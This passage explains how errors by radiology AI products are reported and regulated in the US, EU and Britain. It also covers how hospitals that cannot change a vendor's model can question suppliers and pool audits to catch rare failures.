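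American manufacturers must report to the FDA if a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report a malfunction that harmed nobody. If an AI misses a pneumothorax and a radiologist catches it in time, the regulator may therefore never find out. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting such near misses because another hospital may not have the same safeguards.

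Stogiannos and colleagues note that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation and AI Act both require human oversight and surveillance of devices after they go on sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a notified body, an organisation that assesses devices before sale, must approve changes to a certified device that could affect its safety or performance. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. The AI Act allows planned changes to systems that continue to learn if the developer documented those changes at the first assessment.

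Many products in Britain carry the EU's CE mark, so the European rules on changes apply to them too. British regulations also require manufacturers to monitor their devices in proportion to the risk. The College tells hospitals to report incidents to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), including those that almost caused an injury, whether or not the vendor is involved.

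### When a hospital cannot change the model

Most of these rules apply to manufacturers, and hospitals often cannot see or change the model. The Adelaide team could retrain the New York model only because its weights were public, and Condon and colleagues note that weights are generally unavailable. A hospital that finds a failure in a commercial product usually has to either limit its own use of the product or persuade the vendor to fix it.

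The College suggests that hospitals ask suppliers how they investigate false positives and false negatives that customers report, whether they retest the product after updates or on new scanners, and whether they tell customers about incidents at other sites. These questions are useful because, as Stogiannos and colleagues point out, vendors do not always monitor their products after sale. A hospital has the most influence before it signs a contract, when it can require test access, notice of updates and help with local thresholds as conditions of purchase.

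Hospitals can also compare results with others that use the same product. The College keeps a register of AI products in use, so departments can find one another and combine their audits. A failure that affects one patient a year at each hospital would be hard to recognise at any one of them, but 20 hospitals together would see about 20 cases a year.
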